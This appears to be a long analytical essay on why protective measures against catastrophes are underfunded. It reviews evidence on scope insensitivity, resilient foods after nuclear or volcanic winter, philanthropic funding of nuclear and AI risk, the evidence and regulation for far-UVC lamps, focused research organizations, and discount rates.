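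*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee in advance based on the risk they create, so those who take more care would pay less. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The rewards are meant to encourage honesty, but developers would still gain from a low estimate, and nobody could check the estimate against past catastrophes.

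Officials who fail to prepare also face little risk of punishment. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians have little reason to consider exotic risks because they will probably never have to answer for ignoring them. This explains why officials fail to prepare better than it explains the danger of war. The threat of punishment can't prevent a volcanic eruption, and leaders who might start a nuclear war already have reason to fear for their own lives.

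### What the bird study found

The most famous evidence that people are numb to large numbers is a study in which they offered about $80 to save birds, regardless of how many would be saved. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Respondents read about migrating birds that died in ponds of waste oil and said what they would pay for covers over the ponds. The covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire.

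The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The averages exclude 350 answers, mostly from people who gave no number or refused to pay as a protest. The remaining answers varied so much that the true difference between the smallest and largest versions could have been as much as $37. Even then, people would be paying less than 50 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds.

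Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the government to use similar surveys to claim damages. The company therefore stood to gain from results that made such surveys look unreliable, though one of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had not influenced which studies were done or how they were conducted.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who thought in percentages might reasonably have seen little difference. A few very large offers also distorted the averages. When Carson analysed the data without the most extreme answers, people offered $47 to save almost none of the birds and about $17 more to save 2%. A smaller study of 87 people with the same questionnaire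 found median offers of $25, $30 and $50.

Carson had an interest in the dispute too, having led Alaska's survey of the spill's damage. But the paper lists more than 30 other tests, and most contradict the idea that people always ignore quantity. It also corrects two well-known examples that also appear in *Scope Insensitivity*, a popular essay. The essay reports that people in Toronto would pay little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted lakes than to clean up those in one region. It also reports that residents of four western US states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. Carson read the original graph as showing a difference of about 50 percent for the lakes. In the wilderness data, people offered an average of $29 for one area and $79 for all 57.

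The dispute over such surveys was still going on when Whitehead (2024) answered a list of objections from Desvousges and others. People usually seem to offer more money for a larger benefit, but much less than in proportion. This is partly reasonable, because few people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds could afford $8,000 to save 200,000.

### One victim and many

Results from experiments about human lives have held up less well. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study in which people gave more to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were about to be chosen. The givers knew nothing else about the losers in either case.

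In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to donate to a hunger charity. People who read about one girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43. Teaching people that donors tend to give more to one identifiable person than to a large group made them give less to the girl but no more to the millions.

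*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the original study and found no effect. Participants made hypothetical donations, which could explain part of the difference. But a separate experiment with 2,003 Americans also found that people were no more willing to help an identified victim than an unidentified one, so the original effect is probably smaller or less general than psychologists thought.

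The finding that people value a life less when more lives are at risk has similar problems. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people preferred saving 4,500 lives in a group of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a group of 250,000. They also asked how many lives a medical treatment must save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated parts of this work with mixed results. In three attempts at the first experiment, people tended to prefer saving lives in the larger group.

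Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the strongest version of these findings. If people care only a little more about 5 billion deaths than about 5 million, they will still spend far too little on preventing the larger disaster. Numbness matters mainly when people think about strangers. Someone deciding what to pay to lower their own risk of death doesn't have to imagine billions of others, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the United States is based on that kind of choice.

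### Growing food without much sunlight

A large nuclear war could set cities on fire and fill the upper atmosphere with soot. A huge volcanic eruption could fill it with sulphur. Either would make summers colder and darker, and harvests would fail in many countries at once. The cold could last for years, but the world's grain stores would run out within months.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, or ALLFED, studies what people could eat if cold caused harvests to fail. The field began with *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. The cheapest measures are rationing, saving food for the coldest years, and eating grain that would otherwise go to animals or fuel. Farmers could also plant cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and wheat in places that are now too warm for them, and build simple greenhouses in the tropics.

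Seaweed needs little light and grows quickly on ropes at sea. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Much of it would have to go to animals or fuel, since seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on. Factories could make other foods without sunlight. Some bacteria feed on natural gas and can be dried into a protein powder, which companies already sell as animal feed. Converted paper mills could turn wood into sugar.

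Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, used a computer model to find the best mix of these foods after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They concluded that the new foods and continued trade could feed everyone. This is close to a best case, because real governments would be improvising after a war and might ban food exports. People who got enough calories could also still be malnourished. Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) found that diets in such a disaster could lack calcium, iodine and vitamin B12, and suggested adding nutrients to cheap foods.

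### How severe would nuclear winter be?

Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can block sunlight for years.

In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on cities in India and Pakistan would put 5 million tonnes of soot high into the atmosphere and cool the planet by about 1.25 °C. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and found that little of the soot would rise so high. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire too soon. In 2020 scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the cooling depended heavily on how much fuel a city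 contains, ranging from little cooling if the areas burned were thinly built to years of it if they were dense.

Real fires give mixed evidence for nuclear winter. In 1991 some scientists warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might ruin harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed low. About 1 million tonnes of smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere, and it rose further as sunlight warmed it. This supports one step of the theory but can't confirm the effects of 150 million tonnes. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* recommends that several independent teams simulate the same war, as climate scientists do for global warming.

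Crop estimates are just as sensitive to the amount of soot. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, from researchers at Pennsylvania State University, projects that world maize production would fall by about 7 percent after a regional war and 80 percent after a global one. Faster-maturing varieties would help somewhat, but farmers would need the seed at once, so the researchers suggest preparing emergency seed kits.

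Volcanic winters are less speculative because they have happened before. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, summer frosts ruined harvests in Europe and North America. Eruptions of that size may happen only once or twice in a thousand years, so people have forgotten the danger.

### What preparation would cost

Stockpiling a year of grain for 8 billion people would take about 1.75 billion tonnes and cost roughly $440 billion at $250 a tonne, not counting storage or the price increase such large purchases would cause. Research, pilot factories and emergency plans would cost far less. Denkenberger and colleagues have modelled a programme costing about $100 million.

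Suppose such a programme stays useful for 20 years, and each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a war that leads to a severe winter. Suppose that 4 billion people would otherwise starve, and that the preparations save 1 percent of them, or 40 million. The programme then saves 800,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If the winter is ten times less likely and the preparations save a tenth as many people, the cost rises to $12,500 a life. Another tenfold error would raise it to $125,000. That is still far below the US government's standard of $11.8 million a life, but much more than the best charities in poor countries spend to save one.

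The 1 percent is the weakest number, because nobody knows how much a plan written today would add to what desperate governments would do anyway, or how many factories would survive the war. The odds of war are also disputed. ALLFED, commenting on an outside assessment, *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, objected that it assumed too low a chance of war and too few explosions.

A 2022 model by Denkenberger and colleagues compared the long-term benefits of funding resilient foods and AI safety. One version, based partly on a survey of risk researchers, gave a 99 percent chance that the next dollar would do more good if spent on food, falling to 86 percent once food research had received $100 million. These percentages account for uncertainty about the numbers in the model but not about whether the model itself is right, which Denkenberger and colleagues concede is very uncertain. Denkenberger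 helped found ALLFED, which would benefit from more funding.

Most of the money has come from charitable donors. Coefficient Giving gave Pennsylvania State University about $3 million for research on emergency foods and Rutgers University about $6 million to model nuclear winter. ALLFED (2023) reported that it had moved more of its effort into policy, including response plans for the United States, Australia and Argentina. It published 16 research papers in 2025 but was also appealing for donations that year to keep its work going.

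### The MacArthur Foundation leaves

Charities have also paid for work to make nuclear war less likely, such as research on arms control and informal talks between rival governments. The MacArthur Foundation had funded this work for about 40 years when it announced in late 2020 that it would withdraw. By its own estimate, it was supplying about 45 percent of the philanthropic money for independent groups in the field. Estimates put the total from all philanthropic funders at just under $50 million a year, about half the production budget of the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*.

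The MacArthur Foundation closed its nuclear programme in 2023, but not because its grants had failed. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports that a 2020 evaluation found its grantees had a significant effect on nuclear risk. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the foundation's goals, which included an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that 87 organizations had received grants since 2014. The foundation's final evaluation acknowledged that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment".

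There seems to be no published total for 2025 or 2026. If other donors had kept their giving steady, the total would have fallen below $30 million a year. Some new donors have arrived, including a nuclear policy fund run by Longview Philanthropy, so the real figure may be higher. Replacing the lost grants would cost about $20 million a year. MacArthur could still afford that, since its charitable spending on all causes in 2025 was about $647 million, according to its *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*.

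The foundation's desire for visible progress towards a large goal by a fixed date explains this withdrawal better than Wiener's three causes do. Success in this field mostly means that nothing happens, and the largest changes depend on a few governments that no charity controls. Wiener's causes fit poorly because people can picture a nuclear explosion, and the foundation's staff had studied the danger for decades.

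### Risks that won money without a catastrophe

AI safety is harder for the theory to explain. Charities expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, dozens of times what they give to nuclear risk, although AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. But most of the money comes from a few very rich donors, who can act on an argument without waiting for the public to agree. Wiener's account may therefore fit voters better than philanthropists.

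Governments have sometimes acted early too. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were at risk of theft or sale. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution with the plan for securing them, and foundations with funding the experts' work. Congress at first resisted giving money to an old enemy. That November the Harvard researchers briefed senators, and the Senate soon voted 86 to 8 for a programme of up to $400 million. A near miss had helped the experts' case, because the failed coup in Moscow three months earlier showed how easily control of the weapons could slip.

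American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion on the Y2K bug, which could make computers misread the year 2000. They had never seen a large-scale failure of this kind, but programmers could demonstrate it on a single machine, and everyone knew the date. A company that did nothing would have suffered the damage itself and faced lawsuits the next week. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had done much less, so some of the money was probably wasted.

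Films and novels have a weaker record of changing opinion or policy. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, but surveys found little change in their views on arms policy. Wiener thinks Hollywood can even make disasters seem silly. Asteroid detection got its first firm target in 1998, the year two films about impacts came out, but Congress had already asked for a plan in 1994, when astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter.

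Fiction may have more influence when it reaches someone in power. Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack on New York, and asked officials and scientists how realistic it was. In June 1998 he asked Congress for an extra $294 million for defences against such attacks, including a stockpile of medicines. The novel was not the only influence, since a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway three years earlier.

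Most of these successes involved expert advocacy, but advocacy alone is rarely enough. Researchers have promoted resilient foods since 2014 but have won little funding. They have had no recent near miss, no deadline and no powerful sponsor, and scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. A large eruption that spoiled one harvest might bring in more money. But if Yudkowsky is right about floods, governments might then prepare for only one bad harvest.

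## Technologies that fit no institution's remit

Research on resilient foods, which are meant to feed people through years of failed harvests, is also not clearly any government agency's job. Agriculture ministries support farmers in ordinary years, and disaster agencies deliver relief. Other protective technologies stall in the same way, even when nobody opposes them. The remaining work is too applied and needs too large a team for a typical university grant. Investors avoid it because the results would help competitors too much, and no agency has a duty to do it.

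### Between discovery and product

*Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) divides an industrial technology into parts that attract different amounts of private money. Governments fund basic science, and companies pay for the products they sell. Two parts fall in between: "generic technology", which shows that an idea can work, and "infratechnology", the measurement methods, data and standards that a whole industry relies on. Companies pay for some of both, but too little, because their competitors also benefit.

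Suppose a new kind of lamp might safely kill germs in the air. A physicist can get a grant to study how the light damages a virus, and a company will pay to design a lamp it can sell. Neither has much reason to pay for a trial of whether people in rooms with the lamp get sick less often, because every lamp maker could use the result.

Tassey names four causes of underinvestment: complexity, timing, economies of scale and scope, and spillovers to other firms. The lamp trial would suffer from all four because it needs physicists, doctors and building engineers, takes several winters, produces little evidence if it is small, and helps rival manufacturers. But Tassey also warns that research worth more to society than to the company doing it is not always underfunded, because the company's own share of the benefit may be reason enough to do the work.

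In a 2022 *Nature* article, Adam Marblestone and co-authors proposed a new kind of organization for such work, the focused research organization (FRO). An FRO is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team that pursues one defined goal, such as a tool or a data set, and has tens of millions of dollars to spend over about five years. Large engineering projects are hard to run in university laboratories because the laboratories rely on students and young researchers who need papers under their own names. An ordinary start-up can hire the right team, but its investors expect a profit.

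### What earns researchers money and credit

Grant reviewers seem to mark down unusual ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) asked 142 scientists at a leading US medical school to score 15 randomly assigned research proposals each. They measured novelty by how unusual each proposal's combination of topics was. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. The experiment can't show that the reviewers were wrong, because many novel ideas fail.

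Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years at a time and tolerates early failure, with similar scientists who relied on ordinary project grants. The Hughes biologists produced 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The institute chose whom to fund and was generous with money, so its patience may explain only part of the difference.

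Testing someone else's idea is neglected because it is not novel enough, so a bias against novelty doesn't explain the neglect. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2012) estimated that only about 1 percent of articles published in 100 psychology journals since 1900 were replications, which repeat an earlier study to check it. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared findings that held up in three large replication projects with findings that didn't. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations, and only 12 percent of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. A scientist who wants citations therefore does better to publish a surprising result than to check one carefully.

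Maintenance has similar problems. In 2015, Teresa Attwood and colleagues looked for 326 biological databases that had existed in 1997 and found that more than 60 percent had disappeared. Better databases had replaced some of them. None of these studies measured protective technologies separately, but protective work involves a lot of testing and maintenance.

### How far-ultraviolet light cleans air

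Hospitals began using ultraviolet light against germs in the 1930s. Ordinary germicidal lamps emit 254-nanometre light, which damages the genetic material of microbes but can also burn skin and eyes. Installers therefore point these lamps at the air above people's heads or use them in empty rooms.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a short wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018) explain in *Far-UVC light* that biological material absorbs it so strongly that it barely gets past the outer layers of the skin and eye. Bacteria and viruses are much smaller than human cells, so the light can pass through them. In viruses, proteins seem to absorb most of the energy and pass it on to the genetic material. A far-UVC lamp might therefore disinfect all the air in an occupied room.

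Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, tested this in a sealed chamber the size of a small bedroom. They released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously while fresh air replaced the air in the chamber three times an hour. If ventilation provides v air changes an hour, and the lamps remove live germs as fast as u more air changes would, then

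share of germs left = v / (v + u)

Five lamps operating near the international exposure limit left 8 percent of the bacteria alive, so u was about 35. The table compares this result with those for brighter lamps and portable air purifiers.

| Added to three air changes an hour | Extra equivalent air changes | Germs left in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Small air purifier | 6 | 33% |
| Large air purifier | 16 | 16% |
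| Five far-UVC lamps near the international limit | 35 | 8% |
| Five far-UVC lamps near the American limit for skin | 184 | 1.6% |

(The lamp rows are measurements. The purifier rows apply the formula to typical purifiers.)

The brighter lamps clean the air five times as fast as the dimmer ones but remove only another 6 percent of the original germs. A large purifier already removes 84 percent, though, unlike the lamps, it makes noise.

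*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure far-UVC's effect on airborne virus in an occupied room. The room was at Columbia University, where staff clean mouse cages and the used bedding releases a mouse virus that is harmless to people. The team switched four lamps on and off in alternate weeks for four months and found 99.8 percent less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on. But the result is based on 20 air samples, and laboratory measurements of the virus imply that the lamps were too dim to have such a large effect. Uneven airflow in the room may be part of the reason. The study is good evidence that the lamps work in a real room, but weaker evidence of how well they work.

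### Eyes, skin and ozone

Two organizations set the most widely used exposure limits, and they disagree. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional body, allows 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin.

Sugihara, Kaidzu and colleagues exposed five volunteers to far-UVC doses of up to 75 millijoules and found no clinically significant eye damage (*Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐C lamp irradiation*, 2024). They also found no harm in a three-year study of doctors who worked under far-UVC lamps (*Ocular safety of 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐c full‐room germicidal irradiation*, 2024), but that study covered only four doctors, who spent about five to seven hours a week in the room.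 An employee of the lamp maker Ushio co-wrote both papers.

*The impact of far-UVC radiation (200–230 nm) on pathogens, cells, skin*, a review of a century of data, reports that most laboratory studies found no damage at doses well above those needed to kill germs, but at least five found damage to cells at much lower doses. *222-Nanometer Far-UVC Exposure Results in DNA Damage and Transcriptional Changes* describes an experiment in which exposed skin and eye cells survived but had damaged DNA. Cells in a dish lack the dead outer layer that protects living skin, so this may not happen in people. Nobody has yet followed a large group of people through decades of exposure.

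Far-UVC also splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, tested lamps in a small, poorly ventilated conference room. They concluded that one lamp, which the maker considers enough for the room, made no significant difference to ozone levels, though the room's average went from 3.4 parts per billion below that of the lounge outside to 0.6 below. Four much brighter lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion, compared with a US limit of 70 for outdoor air.

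Ozone also reacts with other substances indoors, including the oils on people's skin. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* modeled a kitchen in which far-UVC raised ozone to 11 times its level under ordinary lighting. Good ventilation removes most of the ozone, but the lamps are most useful in poorly ventilated rooms.

### Do fewer people fall ill?

Cleaner air is worth paying for only if it prevents disease, and the evidence that it does is much weaker. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) studied 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes over one winter. One home had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, infections treated in hospital were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms than in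 the homes without lamps. They were 31 percent lower in the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

It would be odd for more lamps to prevent fewer infections. The researchers didn't assign the homes at random, and the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The infection count also included urinary and bloodstream infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one researcher was affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary. With only one home in each lamp group, the results could reflect almost any difference between the homes.

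Randomized trials of other air-cleaning devices have found little or no benefit. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were 9 percent less frequent with the devices on, but the difference was not statistically significant. An unplanned analysis of the trend over time did find a significant reduction of 12 percent. A British trial of air purifiers in 95 care homes found no reduction in winter infections. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* suggests that purifiers help only if homes use them properly.

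The lamps could clean the air very well and still have only a modest effect on infections. The Australian devices were only in shared spaces, but residents can also catch a virus in their bedrooms or from a carer at close range. If 10 percent of infections spread through the air of the treated rooms, removing 90 percent of the germs there would prevent 9 percent of all infections.

An effect that small is hard to detect. The Australian team planned its trial to detect a 50 percent reduction, and its main analysis included 475 infections. A trial would need about 2,800 infections, six times as many, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction. That standard calculation treats infections as independent, but they come in outbreaks, so the real number would be higher.

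Larger and better-controlled trials are under way or awaiting results. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. Hidden filters block the light in some devices, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. The last test period ended in April 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, sets out the plan for a randomized far-UVC trial in care homes in Nova Scotia, Canada. That trial enrolled 550 people and finished in May 2025, according to AI Analytics' *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet.

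Hospitals have even less evidence to rely on. PreMiEr (2026), a research centre that studies microbes in buildings, reviewed far-UVC studies in health care and found the evidence limited and inconsistent, with most studies short and few done during routine care. Its researchers have planned a randomized trial in two Bolivian hospitals, but according to PreMiEr it will measure microbes around sinks, not infections in patients. In October 2026 a Canadian coalition announced hospital pilots of conventional ultraviolet devices and said it hopes the pilots will show less respiratory illness (CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026)). So far the coalition has only letters of intent from the health authorities.

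### Where each payer stops

The Danish home with lamps only in common rooms used 30 for its 76 residents. Far-UVC lamps cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each. If they cost $1,000 installed and last three years, that home would pay about $130 per resident per year. At the Australian infection rate, a 9 percent reduction would then cost about $1,700 per infection prevented, and a 30 percent reduction about $500. A public health system might accept either price, since some of these infections lead to hospital stays. But the care home has to buy the lamps, and it usually doesn't pay for those hospital stays.

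Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) modelled Switzerland and Germany in *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* and found the lamps highly cost-effective for society, both in normal winters and in pandemics. They also say the lamps need real-world validation, and a careful buyer would probably wait for it.

Lamp makers have paid for some safety studies and small trials. They have less reason to pay for a large infection trial, since a negative result could ruin the market. US rules give them another reason to avoid one. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates germ-killing lamps but doesn't make companies prove that the lamps work before selling them. A company that promises fewer infections may also have to meet the FDA's requirements for medical claims, which it can often avoid by promising only cleaner air.

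This division of responsibility also confuses buyers. In *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices*, Martonicz (2026) reports that an expert panel urged hospital staff to check a device's legal status themselves instead of relying on the seller. In December 2026, a trade publication was still explaining the rules to hospital purchasing teams (Martonicz's *AHE Exchange 2026 Clarifies FDA Oversight of Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices*).

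No US federal agency has general responsibility for indoor air, because the Clean Air Act covers outdoor air. State and local governments set building codes. ASHRAE, a society of building engineers, published a standard in 2023 for reducing airborne infection indoors, but owners must follow it only where a local code requires it. In Germany, the government's radiation protection commission (SSK) points out that employers must keep workers' ultraviolet exposure within limits based on those of ICNIRP, the international body for non-ionizing radiation protection, and that some sensitive workers need more protection (*Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people*, 2023).

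Safety standards for the lamps, a clear example of Tassey's infratechnology, are also unfinished. A draft international standard on germicidal lamps is due to be published in October 2027, according to its catalogue entry, IEC's *Germicidna oprema* (2026). A revised standard on human exposure reached its final draft in 2026, according to ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026). Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) calls the lack of formal limits and common product standards a major reason hospitals hesitate to adopt the lamps.

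Public research funders have paid for parts of the work. The US government gave Columbia University $658,000 in fiscal year 2024 to study far-UVC's health hazards, according to NIH RePORTER's *Testing health hazards from implementation of far-UVC irradiation as an intervention technology*. Nova Scotia's research agency put $1.7 million into the care-home trial in 2021, according to Hospital News' *Will UV lights installed in long-term care facilities reduce respiratory viral infections*, and Research Nova Scotia (2023) later announced another $1.1 million. The trial's funding came from a province with a local research team and many elderly residents, although the results would be useful everywhere.

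### Perhaps the gap is justified

Funders may also have stayed away because air cleaning is unproven. Harvard researcher Michael Klompas, quoted in Facilities Dive, calls it an "enticing option" but says the data so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

Such doubts have a precedent. In the early 1940s the engineer William Wells and colleagues found that conventional ultraviolet lamps in classrooms reduced the spread of measles, but later studies did not reproduce this result. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* reports that most people lost interest in the method because of these failures and the arrival of new antibiotics and vaccines. Researchers now think the pupils in the later studies infected one another outside the treated rooms. If so, the lamps may have worked, but putting them only in classrooms still didn't prevent much disease.

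Klompas's argument is a good reason not to buy lamps for every care home now, but a weaker reason not to fund a larger trial, since that is how anyone would find out whether they work. The Nova Scotia trial cost at least 2.8 million Canadian dollars for 550 people. At the same cost per person, a trial of about 2,300 people, six times the size of the Australian one, would cost roughly 12 million Canadian dollars, or a little under 10 million US dollars.

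The earlier estimate of pandemic costs implies an expected loss to the United States of $160 billion a year. A $10 million trial would be worth its cost if it had a 1 percent chance of leading to lamps that saved about 0.6 percent of one year's expected loss, after paying for the lamps. That seems a reasonable bet. But even a good trial would leave some doubt about the pandemic benefit, because a care home in winter is a poor stand-in for a city in a pandemic, when people could put lamps in many more of the places where they meet.

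### Institutions built for the gap

Blueprint Biosecurity, a charity-funded non-profit, has tried to take responsibility for far-UVC as a whole. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes the plan the non-profit published in March 2025, which is modelled on drug development. Researchers would first establish the right dose and the biological and chemical effects, then run large randomized trials. The non-profit also co-sponsored a 2024 workshop on regulation and standards, according to the Center for Health Security's *Evaluating the health and policy implications of far UV technology*.

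The money so far is small compared with the cost of a large trial. In October 2025, Blueprint awarded a total of about $1 million to teams testing how well far-UVC works on exhaled germs (UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025)). UNMC said the first results should come in mid-2026, but none seem to be public yet. An applicant's post, *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, shows that by January 2026 Blueprint was also inviting proposals for infection trials. The plan has moved in the right order, but it has not yet established whether the lamps prevent disease.

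Focused research organizations (FROs) have a longer record, though mostly in other fields. Convergent Research, a non-profit that Marblestone co-founded in 2021, has helped launch about ten. One of the clearest successes is the Lean FRO, which has developed Lean since 2023. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Engineers can use it to prove that software does what its designers intended, and Amazon has used it for software that controls who can access data. But Lean was already ten years old and popular when the FRO took over, so its success is better evidence that an FRO can improve and maintain a tool than that it can invent one.

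A focused research organization (FRO) would suit some of the work on far-UVC, such as building cheaper lamps or better instruments for measuring live virus in air. It is a less obvious choice for infection trials, which need many care homes to cooperate and have to wait for the winters when people fall ill.

Governments have begun to copy parts of the model. The United Kingdom set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023 with £800 million. Its programme directors choose ambitious goals and can fund universities, companies and non-profits to pursue them. The law prevents ministers from closing ARIA in its first ten years, which protects it from the election cycle. One of its protective programmes is spending £81 million on early warning of sudden climate changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The programme's five-year projects started only in 2025, so it is too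 early to know whether the warnings will be reliable. In 2025 the government promised ARIA about £1 billion over the following four years, which is less than 3 percent of what Britain's main public research funder spends.

In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme through which it plans to give independent research teams $10 million to $50 million a year each. That could pay for a large infection trial if the foundation considered such a trial part of its remit, but it mostly leaves medical research to the National Institutes of Health.

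Temporary institutions can also leave a gap when their money runs out. The Lean FRO planned from the start to become self-supporting within five years, so it needs other income by 2028. Companies that use Lean will have to decide whether to help fund software they can use for free, as OpenSSL's users did before Heartbleed.

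## Moral and cultural values that lower the priority of protection

Some protective technologies may be underfunded because of what people value, since even a new research agency can protect people only if somebody agrees to fund it. If institutions are the main obstacle, people who understand a danger and can share the cost of protection should want more of it than they now get, whereas if values are the main obstacle, they will still turn it down. The surveys of American voters suggest that institutions are the main obstacle for ordinary disasters, since respondents wanted prevention to get a much larger share of the money than governments give it. The answer is less clear when protection would mainly help people who are not yet born, or when it requires people to give up some privacy or freedom.

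### How a discount rate shrinks the future

Suppose a decision today will cause $1 trillion of harm in 200 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that harm counts as about $58 million today, so a government that follows the calculation would not spend $60 million to prevent it. At 2 percent, also an ordinary-looking rate, the same harm counts as about $19 billion, more than 300 times as much.

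A discount rate combines two different reasons for giving the future less weight. Impatience, which economists call pure time preference, means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. The other reason is growth. If people in 200 years are much richer, an extra dollar will do them less good than it would do someone today. Leaving out adjustments for risk, the rate is

discount rate = impatience + (growth × μ)

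Here μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) advised the British Treasury to use 0.5 percent for impatience, 1.5 percent for growth and 1.25 for μ. A μ of 1.25 means that a pound counts about 2.4 times as much if it goes to someone with half the income.

Over 200 years, discounting for impatience alone, at 0.5 percent a year, would reduce $1 trillion to $369 billion, while discounting for growth alone would reduce it to about $24 billion. So with these numbers, most of the discounting comes from the assumption that people will be nearly 20 times as rich.

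| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | $1 trillion of harm in 200 years counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Higher of the two standard US rates | $1.3 million |
| 5.5% | William Nordhaus on climate change, 2007 | $22 million |
| 3% | Lower of the two standard US rates | $2.7 billion |
| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | $19 billion |
| 1.4% | Nicholas Stern on climate change, 2006 | $62 billion |
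| 0.5% | British allowance for impatience alone | $369 billion |

(The table applies each rate unchanged for the whole 200 years.)

### Is impatience a good reason?

Frank Ramsey, the economist behind the formula, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments out of impatience was "ethically indefensible". On this view, a death in 2226 is as bad as a death today. Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, largely agreed. He used a rate of 0.1 percent, and only to account for the chance that humanity might not survive.

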